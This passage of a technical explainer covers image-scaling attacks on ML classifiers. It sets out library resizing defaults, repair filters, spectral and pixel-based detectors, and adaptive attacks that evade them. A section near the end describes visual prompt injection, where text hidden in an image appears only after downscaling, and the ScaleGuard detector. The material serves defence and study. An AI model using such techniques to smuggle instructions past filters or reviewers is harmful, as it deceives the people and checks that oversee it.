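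Pillow adopted these kernels to improve picture quality, years before anyone described the attack. According to the release notes for Pillow *2.7.0*, the bilinear and bicubic methods originally read a fixed 2×2 or 4×4 pixels, which gave unsatisfactory results when a picture shrank. Version 2.7.0 replaced these fixed sizes with kernels that widen the more a picture is shrunk.

### Speed and blur

Reading the whole picture takes longer. Shrinking a 4,000×3,000 photograph to 224×224 requires reading 50,176 pixels with nearest-neighbour scaling and 12 million with area scaling, about 240 times as many. According to the Pillow release notes, the new bilinear and bicubic methods could be slower than the old ones, whose results had been close to nearest-neighbour quality. Developers satisfied with that quality could therefore switch to nearest-neighbour scaling and gain a lot of speed. However,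 nearest-neighbour scaling is the library's most vulnerable method.

Quiring and colleagues timed the scaling of 2,000 pictures on a server with a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Area scaling was much slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, but took far less time than VGG19 needed to classify the result. The delay matters more in a real-time system, or where a fast graphics chip runs the network and an ordinary processor does the resizing.

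Averaging can also blur detail that a classifier needs. Lohn's test, in which antialiasing reduced the hidden pictures to chance level, put the loss on clean pictures at about two percentage points. The methods differ in how much they blur. Pillow's *Concepts* rates them with stars:

| Pillow method | Quality when shrinking | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | none | ★★★★★ |
| Box (area scaling) | ★ | ★★★★ |
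| Bilinear | ★ | ★★★ |
| Bicubic | ★★★ | ★★ |
| Lanczos | ★★★★ | ★ |

Pillow's documentation gives its box filter, a form of area scaling, only one star for shrinking quality, whereas OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* recommends area scaling as the method that generally looks best for shrinking. The two ratings are compatible because OpenCV's other methods skip pixels, while Pillow's higher-rated filters use every pixel, so a developer using Pillow can get a sharper picture than area scaling gives without skipping any.

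### Attacks designed for area scaling

The standard attack changes rows and columns separately, but area scaling works on rectangular blocks. Quiring and colleagues therefore wrote two new attacks for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs around it.

The first attack makes the smallest total change that gives each block the average the target requires. In practice, this spreads the change evenly over the block. The second attack changes as few pixels as possible. It turns pixels white one at a time to brighten a block, or black to darken it, and adjusts the last pixel to match the required average exactly.

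If every pixel in a 4×4 grey block has a value of 100 and the target is 180, the pixel values must rise by a total of 16 × 80 = 1,280 levels. The first attack raises all sixteen pixels by 80. The second turns eight pixels white, which adds 155 levels each, and raises a ninth by 40. It leaves seven pixels unchanged, but the sum of its squared changes is almost twice that of the first attack.

Area scaling stops an attacker from hiding the change to an image, but not from controlling the classifier's input. Both attacks made VGG19 give the target's label every time, but parts of the target were visible in every attack image. The average PSNR was 8.6 dB for the first attack and 6.7 dB for the second. The second attack usually changed around half the pixels. A few images needed only 28% changed, but the source was no longer recognisable even in the best five.

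These averages agree with the PSNR formula. For area scaling, the formula reduces to 20 log₁₀(255/δ), so 8.6 dB corresponds to a typical difference δ of about 95 levels between the target and the shrunken source. That is plausible for two unrelated photographs. Under nearest-neighbour scaling at β = 10, the same difference would give 28.6 dB.

The first attack also shows why the target has to be visible. It replaces the average of each block with the target's value and keeps the variation within the block, so the attack image is the target enlarged to full size, with the fine texture of the source on top. From a distance, a viewer sees mainly the target.

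To make the attacker's task easier, the team then searched their photographs for the source whose shrunken copy was closest to each target, and kept the 100 best pairs. Average PSNR rose to 16 dB for the first attack and 12 dB for the second, but the researchers could still see the target in every image. This is the least certain of their results on area scaling, because 16 dB is slightly above the 15 dB below which they count an attack as failed, and they judged the images themselves instead of asking the 36 participants. An attacker with millions of photographs could find closer pairs, but the more the source resembles the target, the less the attacker has to hide.

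Area scaling offers no protection against pictures that hide a broad shape under fine texture.

### An attack designed for Pillow

In the standard attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, viewers always spotted the target. To make the changes less visible, Quiring and colleagues let the solver change only two pixels freely, as in the successful attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, and all the others by at most 10 levels. They ran this version on 120 pairs with ratios between 4 and 5.

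The attack's success rate against the classifier fell to 0% for bilinear scaling and 0.83% (one picture in 120) for bicubic scaling. In most cases no solution existed, and the attack left several columns of the source unchanged. The one successful image showed obvious traces of the target.

The attack fails because of Pillow's weights. In a single column at β = 4, the two middle pixels of a bilinear window have 14/32 of the weight. If every pixel starts at mid-grey (128), turning those two white raises the output by 56 levels. The small changes allowed elsewhere and the free pixels of neighbouring windows add at most another 13. The total is at most 69 levels, but an output pixel must rise by 127 to become white.

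The test covers only one way of limiting the changes, and an attacker could allow four or eight free pixels. But the PSNR limit for Pillow's bilinear method applies however the attacker distributes the changes. The limit is about 10 dB at β = 4 for a typical difference of 80 levels.

### Rebuilding the pixels that the resizer reads

Area scaling and antialiasing dilute the altered pixels but don't remove them. If an attacker prepares a picture for nearest-neighbour scaling at β = 4 and changes the sampled pixels by 80 levels, area scaling leaves an error of 5 levels in each output pixel. That is too little to show the target, but Quiring and colleagues found that such traces sometimes caused the classifier to choose a wrong label. They therefore designed two filters that replace the altered pixels before resizing.

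The selective median filter works as follows:

1. From the resizing method and the output size, it calculates which source pixels the resizer will read.
2. Around each of these pixels it places a window of 2β_h × 2β_v pixels.
3. It discards every pixel in the window that the resizer will also read, because the attacker may have altered those too.
4. It takes the median of the rest, the middle value when they are in order of brightness, and writes it into the pixel at the centre.

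The resizer then shrinks the repaired picture as usual. The filter processes every picture the same way, without first checking for an attack.

The nine-pixel attack row from the explanation of the attack was 140, 62, 138, 141, 225, 139, 143, 60, 142. The resizer copies pixels 1, 4 and 7, which are 62, 225 and 60. The filter's window around pixel 4 is six pixels wide. Apart from the pixels that the resizer reads, it contains 138, 141, 139 and 143, so the filter replaces 225 with their median, 140. The windows around pixels 1 and 7 are cut off at the ends of the row, and there the filter replaces 62 with 140 and 60 with 142. The row now shrinks to 140, 140 and 142, close to the 142, 145 and 140 of the unaltered source.

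A median is harder to manipulate than an average. One white pixel among a hundred grey ones shifts the average but barely moves the median. An attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window to set the median to a particular value.

The selective random filter uses the same windows and discards the same pixels as the median filter, but copies one of the remaining pixels at random. It is faster because it doesn't have to sort the window. Its running time depends only on the number of repaired pixels, while the median filter's grows with that number times β_h·β_v. But the random filter makes the small picture noisier, and the same upload can produce a slightly different classifier input each time.

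Both filters depend on pixels that the resizer doesn't use. OpenCV's bicubic method uses every pixel at β = 4, so a filter can only rebuild the heavily weighted pixels from the lightly weighted ones.

### How well the filters restored the original label

Quiring and colleagues tested the filters on the attack images that had fooled VGG19 and looked like their source. After filtering, VGG19 gave none of these images the target's label. The table shows how often filtering restored the prediction for the original source, and how often it left the prediction for a clean picture unchanged.

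| Library and method | Median, attacked | Median, clean | Random, attacked | Random, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 100.0% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| TensorFlow nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 100.0% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
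| TensorFlow bicubic | 100.0% | 99.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 100.0% | 99.6% | 88.1% | 90.4% |

The random filter has nearly the same rates on attacked and clean pictures, so most of its errors must come from the noise it adds, not from remains of the attack. The noise does the least harm with bilinear scaling, which averages up to four rebuilt pixels, and the most with nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies a single one. The random filter loses one clean prediction in ten, which is a lot for a service that is rarely attacked. The median filter loses about one in a hundred. Both losses might be larger under a stricter test than the team's usual top-five comparison.

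The filters also made the attack images more similar to their sources, with PSNR values above 25 dB. Both filters took longer than plain nearest-neighbour scaling, but just over a tenth of the time of a pass through VGG19.

### Attackers who know about the filter

To get past the median filter, an attacker has to make the median of each window equal to the value already planted at its centre. If the planted value is brighter than the median, the cheapest way is to take the neighbours between the two and raise them to the planted value, starting with the brightest. Suppose k neighbours remain in the window, where k is odd, and l of them are darker than the planted value. The number that must change is

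$$l-\frac{k+1}{2}+1$$

If all 95 neighbours are darker than the planted value, the attacker has to change 48 of them. If 20 are already at least as bright, 28 changes are enough. Quiring and colleagues proved that no attack can succeed with fewer or smaller changes, provided that the windows don't overlap. The windows do overlap in the actual filter, so an attacker may use one changed pixel in several windows, which the proof doesn't cover.

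Against the random filter, the attacker fills part of each window with the planted value, replacing the neighbours that are already closest to it. The paper argues that this filter is hard to predict, and counts 4 million combinations for a ratio of 5 and an output of 200×200 pixels (40,000 repaired pixels times 100 candidates each). The filter chooses each pixel independently, so the number of possible outputs is far greater, but the attacker doesn't have to guess any of them. If the planted value fills 60% of every window, about 60% of the output pixels will show the target whichever pixels the filter picks.

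The team limited the share of each window that these attacks could change. The median filter withstood the attacks until the limit reached about 40%, and the random filter withstood them until it was higher still. A few attacks reached the target class at a limit of 20%, but their images were already a mixture of source and target. In a viewer study of the attacks on the median filter, participants noticed the target in the vast majority of cases. In a few others, the picture was so distorted that they could hardly identify anything.

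The Braunschweig group recommends area scaling where equal weighting doesn't disturb later steps, and a filter where a system has to keep a vulnerable resizing method or recover the original label. The evidence for area scaling is stronger in one respect, because a short calculation shows that it protects any model, whatever the source and target. The evidence for the median filter depends more on experiments with this attack, and later work found a weakness that appears when an attacker also exploits the classifier.

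### Library defaults in 2020 and now

Many developers never choose a resizing method, so whether their classifier is vulnerable depends on the library's default. In Lohn's survey of October 2020, OpenCV and TensorFlow were vulnerable by default. Pillow was harder to attack, and so was PyTorch's image package, torchvision, because it used Pillow for resizing. A faster version of torchvision used OpenCV and had the same weakness as OpenCV. The scientific imaging library scikit-image had antialiasing on by default.

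The defaults have changed in some libraries:

| Library | Default in 2020 | More recent default | Reads every pixel by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Bilinear, fixed kernel | Unchanged | No |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear, antialiasing off | Unchanged | No |
| Pillow | Bicubic, widening kernel (nearest-neighbour until January 2020) | Unchanged since 2020 | Yes, for most image types |
| torchvision | Bilinear through Pillow | Bilinear, antialiasing on | Yes |
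| Keras | Resized with Pillow | Bilinear, antialiasing off (Keras 3) | No |

OpenCV's documentation recommends area scaling for shrinking images but lists bilinear scaling as the default, so a developer who specifies only an image and a size gets bilinear scaling, which is vulnerable to the attack.

Similarly, TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* defaulted to bilinear scaling without antialiasing in version 2.0 and still did in 2024. In an example from the documentation, shrinking a grid from five rows to three without antialiasing makes the middle row of the result an exact copy of the original middle row. With antialiasing, the rows above and below would each contribute about 22%. Turning antialiasing on widens the kernel for bilinear and bicubic scaling. According to the documentation, the setting has no effect on nearest-neighbour scaling, which stays vulnerable, or on area scaling, which always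 antialiases.

Pillow made its default resizing method safer in January 2020. The default changed from nearest-neighbour to bicubic scaling, according to Pillow's *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* (2020). Version 6.0, which the Braunschweig group tested, still had the old default for developers who called Pillow directly. The change does not protect pure black-and-white pictures or palette pictures, which store each pixel as the number of an entry in a table of colours, because Pillow always resizes both kinds with nearest-neighbour scaling. Software can avoid the problem by converting such pictures to full colour before resizing them.

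The widening kernel explains Pillow's resistance to the attack better than resizing in several steps, which is the reason Lohn gave. Pillow does offer a faster two-step option, but according to the same release notes, it is off by default in the main resizing function.

Before version 0.17, torchvision's *Resize* antialiased Pillow images by default but not tensors, the arrays of numbers on which PyTorch computes. Two programs with the same line of resizing code could therefore pass different small pictures to the same model, and only the program that resized tensors would be vulnerable. Since version 0.17, *Resize* has antialiased both by default. Antialiasing applies only to bilinear and bicubic scaling, so a developer who selects nearest-neighbour scaling gets no protection.

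Keras, a library for building neural networks, may have moved in the other direction. In 2020 it used Pillow, according to Quiring and colleagues. In Keras 3, the general resizing operation uses bilinear scaling with antialiasing off by default, according to R Documentation's *op_image_resize*, which covers the version for the R programming language. The tool that prepares pictures for the EfficientNet family of classifiers has the same default, according to Keras' *efficientnet image converter*.

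### Settings that travel with a model

A safer library default doesn't apply to a model that specifies its own settings. Software from Hugging Face, which distributes pretrained models, follows the configuration file stored with each model. Hugging Face's *Image Processor* describes torchvision as the default tool for preparing images. Torchvision currently antialiases bilinear and bicubic resizing by default, so these models use antialiasing with those filters unless their own code turns it off.

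EfficientNet shows how a model can end up with the wrong filter. Its developers used bicubic scaling, but Hugging Face's software defaulted to nearest-neighbour until about January 2026. Hugging Face's *Fix EfficientNet image processor default interpolation to BICUBIC* changed the default to match the original model, and does not mention security. Models saved before then may still have the old setting. Hugging Face's *preprocessor config* for one published EfficientNet classifier sets resizing to 300×300 with method 0, the code for nearest-neighbour scaling. That model receives only one in every hundred pixels of a 3,000×3,000 photograph.

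Changing such a setting takes one line of code, but the developer should then measure the model's accuracy again, because a model trained on pictures with jagged edges may be slightly less accurate on smoother ones. For EfficientNet the change should help, since it restores the resizing method used in the original training.

### Limiting the size of uploads

A system that accepts only pictures of the classifier's exact input size never has to resize them. This suits a factory camera with a fixed resolution, but not a website where people upload photographs of different sizes.

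A website could instead limit the scaling ratio. With OpenCV's bilinear method, a limit of 2 would remove most of the attacker's advantage, because the kernel then covers the whole picture. But with a 224×224 classifier, the website would have to reject every picture larger than 448×448, including almost every phone photograph. An app could shrink the photograph before uploading it, but the app would also need a safe resizing method, in case the picture came from an attacker.

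Rejecting only unusual sizes is less effective, because the attack also works at ordinary sizes such as 4,000×3,000, which would not arouse suspicion. A filter could look for sizes that give an exact ratio, which helps the attacker. For this classifier, a ratio of 5 requires a 1,120×1,120 picture.

### Random cropping

Another early proposal was to delete random rows and columns before resizing, so that an attacker can't predict the sampling positions. The number deleted makes a great difference.

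Suppose the software deletes one random column from a picture 1,120 pixels wide and then shrinks the picture to a width of 224 by nearest-neighbour scaling. Everything to the right of the deleted column moves one pixel to the left. Because the picture is now slightly narrower, the sampling positions also move left, by half a pixel at the middle and one pixel at the right edge. After rounding, the two shifts cancel out except between the deleted column and the middle of the picture, so on average three quarters of the sampled columns still land on the altered pixels. If the software also deletes one random row, about 56% of the output pixels still come from the target image.

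Deleting 20 columns works much better, because positions near the middle are typically off by about two pixels. Cropping a random margin of several pixels has a similar effect. The resizer then samples altered pixels mostly by chance, so at a ratio of 5 only about one in 25 of the pixels it samples is altered, and the target becomes noise. That noise remains in the classifier's input and may still cause errors.

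An attacker who expects small shifts can alter a 3×3 patch around each sampling position instead of a single pixel. At a ratio of 10, that changes 9% of the picture instead of 1%, and for a typical difference of 80 levels it lowers the PSNR from 30 dB to about 20.5 dB. The attacker can also submit the same picture repeatedly until a crop is favourable. Random cropping works only if the attacker can't predict the shift or make the attack tolerate it, whereas area scaling forces even an attacker who knows every setting to make visible changes.

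### Showing a person the resized picture

A reviewer who sees the resized image the classifier received will notice a dog where there should be a cat. The reviewer's copy has to be made with the same library, resizing method and output size as the classifier's. A somewhat larger preview of Lohn's altered photograph would still show a sloth. Software can enlarge the classifier's copy for easier viewing, but must not make a separate thumbnail from the original file.

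Human reviewers also need to see the full-size original, because someone who sees only the small picture of a dog, labelled "dog", has no reason to object. If an attacker has hidden a harmless picture in a forbidden one, only the full-size file shows what other users will see. A large service can't have people compare both versions of every upload, but it can have them do so for complaints and spot checks.

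## Detecting altered images

A detector is software that checks every upload for signs of an attack, which human reviewers don't have time to do.

Even a service that uses area scaling may want a detector, because safe resizing doesn't reveal attempted attacks. The altered cat photograph shrinks to a slightly noisy cat, the classifier labels it correctly, and nobody learns that an account is sending manipulated files. In their 2023 study, Quiring and colleagues argue that detection can expose an ongoing attack and help identify the attacker. It also lets people scan an image collection before they rely on it or release it, and protects proprietary systems whose resizing code nobody can change. They add that area scaling is slower than the vulnerable methods, but this favors detection mainly when software checks a picture once and resizes it many times, because a check that reads the whole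 picture also takes time.

In *Decamouflage*, Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020) preferred detection because it leaves the classifier's input unchanged. They objected that switching to area scaling could cause compatibility problems and that repair filters can lower picture quality. The loss of quality has little effect with the median filter, which changed about one clean prediction in a hundred in the Braunschweig tests. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about as many clean pictures.

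### Shrinking and enlarging

One kind of detector works directly on the pixels. The simplest version shrinks the submitted picture A with the classifier's own resizing method, enlarges the result to the original size, and compares this copy, A′, with A. For an ordinary photograph, A′ is a blurred version of A, but for an attack image that looks like a cat, A′ shows a blurred dog.

The nine-pixel row from the explanation of the attack shows the difference. Here nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks each row to three pixels and enlarges it again:

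| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source row | 140 | 142 | 138 | 141 | 145 | 139 | 143 | 140 | 142 |
| Its copy | 142 | 142 | 142 | 145 | 145 | 145 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Attack row | 140 | 62 | 138 | 141 | 225 | 139 | 143 | 60 | 142 |
| Its copy | 62 | 62 | 62 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The mean squared error between a row and its copy is about 9 for the source and 4,436 for the attack. Kim and colleagues compared 1,000 ordinary pictures, whose average error was 219, with 1,000 attack images, and set their threshold at about 1,715. On pictures from a different collection, the test was correct 99.9% of the time.

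One test for an altered image is to shrink it, enlarge the small copy back to full size and compare the result with the image. This test is hard to defeat because enlarging doesn't skip pixels the way shrinking can. Quiring and colleagues checked the enlarging code in OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow and found that it usually uses each pixel of the small copy several times. If the small copy shows a dog, the enlarged copy does too, so the attacker could make the full-size image match it only by making that image look like a dog as well.

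A short calculation shows how little room this leaves. Root-mean-square (RMS) differences obey the triangle inequality, so

$$\mathrm{RMS}(A,A') \;\ge\; \mathrm{RMS}(S,A') - \mathrm{RMS}(A,S)$$

Suppose the enlarged dog A′ differs from the cat photograph by 80 levels, and the attack image A is within 14 levels of that photograph (a PSNR of 25 dB). Then A and A′ differ by at least 66 levels, so the mean squared error is at least about 4,300. The threshold of 1,715 corresponds to a difference of 41 levels. To get below it, the attacker needs a target within about 55 levels of the source, or has to alter the source more visibly. The guarantee is therefore weak for a faint target or a small edit.

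### Choosing a measure of difference

The researchers who automated the attack in 2019 suggested comparing brightness histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness value. An attacker can exploit the fact that a histogram ignores where the pixels are. Quiring and Rieck first tested histograms on attacks that blended a second picture into the whole small copy at 30% strength. The method caught 94.5% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then adjusted the targets so that their histograms resembled those of the sources, and the detection rate fell sharply even though the hidden pictures were still present.

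Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel avoids this weakness. Kim and colleagues reported that mean squared error separated attack images from ordinary ones but that PSNR did not. These findings contradict each other, because PSNR is calculated from mean squared error and any threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. In the 2023 study, both measures scored 98.54%. Quiring and colleagues suspect that the earlier discrepancy came from an integer overflow, which occurs when a number exceeds what its variable can store.

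A third option is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+c_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2}$$

Here μ is a picture's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σ_AB is the covariance of the two pictures. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. The index is 1 for identical pictures, and software can compute it in small windows across the picture.

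### Repairing the suspect pixels

The other pixel-based approach uses the repair filters that can also prevent the attack. The software uses neighbouring pixels to rebuild every pixel that the resizer will read, then measures how much the picture has changed. The median filter changes the three suspect pixels by 78, 85 and 82 levels in the attack row, compared with 2, 5 and 2 in the source row.

At high scaling ratios, the suspect pixels are a small share of the picture, so averaging over all pixels dilutes the difference. This may be why SSIM worked better than PSNR in the 2023 study, where accuracy with the median filter was 99.8% using SSIM and 94.3% using PSNR.

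*Decamouflage* includes a cruder filter that replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby. It spreads the dark altered pixels until the target becomes visible, but erases the bright ones, such as the pixel with value 225 in the attack row. Kim and colleagues measured 99.3% accuracy when they combined this filter with SSIM. In the 2023 study, the same combination reached only 85%, which the researchers say is because the filter doesn't use the known positions of the suspect pixels.

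### Peaks in the Fourier spectrum

The second kind of detector looks for the regular spacing of the altered pixels. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, and the resulting spectrum shows how strong each wave is. In most photographs, the long waves are strongest. The regularly spaced changes add strong short waves, and the image's sizes before and after scaling determine which ones.

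Take a 672×672 picture that shrinks to 224×224, so that the resizer reads pixels 1, 4, 7 and so on. Suppose an attacker brightens each of these pixels in a row by one level. The strength of the wave that repeats u times across the row depends on the sum

$$F(u)=\sum_{p=0}^{223}e^{-2\pi i u(3p+1)/672}=e^{-2\pi i u/672}\sum_{p=0}^{223}e^{-2\pi i u p/224}$$

If u is a multiple of 224, every term in the last sum equals 1, so the total is 224. For any other whole number u, the terms add up to zero. The peaks are therefore at u = 0, 224 and 448. In a row of 672 pixels, a frequency of 448 is equivalent to −224.

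Software usually displays the spectrum with frequency zero in the middle, at index 336. The peaks then lie at 112, 336 and 560 in each direction, which gives nine points. The middle one appears in every picture, so the detector examines the other eight. For other sizes, Quiring and colleagues give the positions as

$$(c_m+k_1m',\; c_n+k_2n'), \qquad |k_1|\le \tfrac{\beta_v}{2},\quad |k_2|\le \tfrac{\beta_h}{2}$$

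where c_m and c_n mark the middle of the spectrum and k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers.

In a real attack, the changes vary from pixel to pixel, which spreads each peak in the frequency spectrum over nearby frequencies. Attacks on bilinear and bicubic scaling alter more pixels but follow the same grid. If the scaling ratio isn't a whole number, the spacing between altered pixels alternates, which adds smaller peaks without removing the main ones.

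The 2023 study uses these positions in two tests. "Peak spectrum" averages the strength in a small window around each expected peak and ranks that average against the rest of the spectrum. "Peak distance" divides the spectrum into sections, finds the strongest point in each, and measures its distance from the expected position. A short average distance indicates an attack.

*Decamouflage* had already used the spectrum, but it only counted bright points, regardless of their position, and flagged any picture with more than one. That rule needs no calibration and took 3 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary desktop computer. But objects with repeating patterns in ordinary photographs also produce bright points, as the 2023 study shows with a car's radiator grille.

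A detector that knows which pixel positions the scaler samples might still mistake a heavily compressed photograph for an attack. JPEG compression works in blocks of 8×8 pixels and can leave a faint grid, which has the same spacing as an attack's altered pixels when the scaling ratio is exactly 8.

### The 2023 comparison

Quiring and colleagues compared 19 detection methods on 585 unaltered photographs and on the successful attack images they had kept, 585 for each of the seven combinations of library and resizing method. They used half of each set to choose thresholds that would give a false-alarm rate of 1%, and tested the methods on the other half.

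The table shows average accuracy for three kinds of attack: replacing the whole small picture, blending in a target at 30% strength, and adding a small black square.

| Method | Whole picture | Faint blend | Small square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Median repair, SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
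| Shrink and enlarge, PSNR | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Median repair, suspect pixels by patch | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Darkest-value filter, SSIM | 85.2% | 60% or less | 49.8% |
| Peak counting from *Decamouflage* | 50.0% | 60% or less | 50.0% |

Several methods almost always caught the cat-to-dog kind of attack. The test half had about 292 attack images per combination, so a method that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of around 1%.

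Peak counting scored 98.9% in its developers' own test and 50% in this one, which is no better than guessing. Half the pictures in this test were altered and the method raised no false alarms, so 50% accuracy means that it flagged nothing. The researchers blame natural peaks in ordinary photographs, but those would have caused false alarms. A version with a threshold fitted to the data reached 77%.

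The pixel-by-pixel comparison failed to detect the faint blend, as the triangle inequality would suggest. If the source and target differ by 80 levels, a blend containing 30% of the target differs from the source by only 24. A faint blend is also less likely to change a classifier's answer, so this failure matters more for people who scan training data.

### Small patches

The black square covered 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the small picture, or 0.4%. Most pixel-based methods missed it because the rest of the picture was unchanged. A patch like this can affect the classification at test time if someone has secretly trained the classifier to react to it.

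The spectrum still has peaks, though weaker ones, and their positions don't depend on where the patch is. Peak spectrum's best accuracy was 89.8%, which includes the unaltered photographs it correctly passed. With a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, that means it caught about 81% of the attacks. For a multicoloured square, accuracy fell to 79%.

To make the repair method more sensitive, the researchers divided the picture into patches and looked for one that the filter had changed much more than the others. The better of two versions reached 76.4%. The researchers describe this as detecting at least three attacks in four, but the same calculation suggests that it detected only about 54% of them.

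In TensorFlow, switching from nearest-neighbour to bicubic scaling raised the accuracy of peak spectrum from 85% to 94%, because the attack has to alter more pixels. The same change lowered the accuracy of the better repair method from 86% to 62%, because the filter has to rebuild more pixels.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Quiring and colleagues then tested attackers who know which detector they face. Against peak spectrum, the attack weakened the telltale waves. Against peak distance, it added decoys elsewhere in the spectrum. Both could defeat detection, at some cost to the picture:

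| Whole-picture attack | Detector's accuracy | Attack success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks left alone | 99.9% | 100% | 23.5 dB |
| Peaks weakened | 63.1% | 83.7% | 18.0 dB |
| Decoys added | 61.9% | 99.3% | 19.4 dB |

These accuracies are not comparable with those in the earlier table. The lowest values in this test were about 33%, which suggests that two thirds of the pictures were altered and that a detector scoring 33% caught none of them. If so, the detectors in the last two rows still caught a little over 40% of the attacks. Stronger decoys, at a PSNR of 18.2 dB, lowered the peak distance detector's accuracy to 50%, which would mean it caught about a quarter of the attacks.

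The researchers consider the pictures with decoys successful attacks because their content remained recognisable, although they lost brightness and contrast. No viewers judged the pictures, and their PSNR of 18 or 19 dB is inconclusive. Evading detection damaged the image less for small patches, where weakening the peaks made the peak spectrum method almost useless while the PSNR stayed above 30 dB.

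JPEG compression was a poor way to hide a whole-picture attack because it weakened the attack while detection stayed accurate. The attack weakened gradually at high quality settings. At quality 90, it still succeeded 85% of the time, and peak distance detected nearly every image. At quality 50, it succeeded only 24% of the time, and detection accuracy was still 99%.

The researchers did not run a new attack on the pixel-based methods. They judged shrinking and enlarging robust because enlarging skips no pixels, and the repair methods robust because the filters had withstood the adaptive attacks of 2020. The second argument is incomplete, because an attacker can evade a detector just by keeping the measured change below a threshold, which may be easier than making the target survive the repair. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker might spread a small pattern over several patches,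 but they did not test this. A later attack that also exploits the classifier evaded some of the earlier detectors.

### Using both kinds

Quiring and colleagues recommend using spectral and pixel-based methods together, because spectral methods are the most accurate against ordinary attacks and pixel-based methods should be harder to evade. In their test, peak distance combined with median repair and SSIM caught every whole-picture attack, with 0.05% false alarms. For small patches, the combination was only slightly more accurate than peak spectrum alone, reaching 92.0% accuracy with 2.0% false alarms, compared with 91.8% accuracy and a similar false-alarm rate.

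The main reason to combine detection methods is therefore to catch attackers who adapt, but the study didn't test such an attacker against a combination. One of the tested groups had two spectral methods and one pixel-based method, so under majority voting an attacker who evaded both spectral methods would escape detection. If a single vote is enough to flag a picture, the attacker has to evade all three methods, but a false alarm from any one of them also flags the picture.

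False alarms could be the larger problem in daily use. Suppose a website receives a million pictures a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector that catches all ten and has a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 10,010 pictures, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. The site could send flagged pictures through a repair filter instead of rejecting them, and look for accounts that trigger the detector repeatedly.

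Scanning a public collection is harder than protecting one classifier, because the person scanning doesn't know which output size an attacker targeted. A single Fourier transform of an image is enough to check every candidate size, since only the expected positions in the transform change, but each extra size adds another chance of a false alarm. All the 2023 tests used an output size of 224×224.

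### Detectors for hidden text

None of these methods suits pictures that hide text as a broad shape under fine texture. Such pictures don't need a regular grid of altered pixels, and their small copies are faithful averages of the originals. A detector therefore has to compare what a model recognizes in the original with what it recognizes in the small copy.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* proposes ScaleGuard, a detector that compares the text found in a 512-pixel view of an image with the text found in nine smaller views, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones.

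ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images and none of the 70 matching clean ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 61% to 24%, whereas median repair, blurring and JPEG compression followed by area scaling made almost no difference. The researchers then retrained their image generator on pictures that had evaded the detector. ScaleGuard rejected 11 of the 40 new attacks, and the success rate fell from 42.5% to 15%.

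ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 70 clean pictures, but with so few pictures tested, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. It also has to examine ten views of every picture, and the researchers did not report how long that takes.

Forensic researchers study the related problem of detecting whether a picture has been resized. *Image Resampling Detection via Spectral Correlation with False Alarm Control* (Li, Bammey and Gardella, 2025) presents a method that looks for correlations that resizing leaves in the Fourier spectrum. This can help establish whether a photograph is authentic, but a positive result would be weak evidence of an image-scaling attack, because people resize pictures for many innocent reasons.

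## How this differs from perturbing the model's input, and how the two combine

The filters and detectors described so far protect against an attacker who hides a second picture in the first. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker instead changes the pixel values slightly, in a pattern computed from the model's decision rule, so that the model gives a different label to a picture that still shows the same thing.

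### Many tiny changes

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda". The researchers then changed the pixel values by about one level out of 255, too little for a person to see, and the network labelled the result "gibbon". *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the example, gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" and 99.3% for "gibbon".

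A simple model shows how such small changes can matter so much. Suppose a program takes a 224×224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is above zero and "cat" otherwise. For one photograph of a cat, the total is −3.

The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by one level, or 1/255, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the total, but all of them push it in the same direction:

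$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The total rises to 2.9 and the answer becomes "dog". If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The total would typically have moved by about 0.015, so random noise of the same strength is harmless to this model.

In general, a linear model computes w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w the list of weights. If no value may change by more than ε, the most effective perturbation is η = ε sign(w), and it gives

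$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

Here n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the total grows with n, even though no value changes by more than ε.

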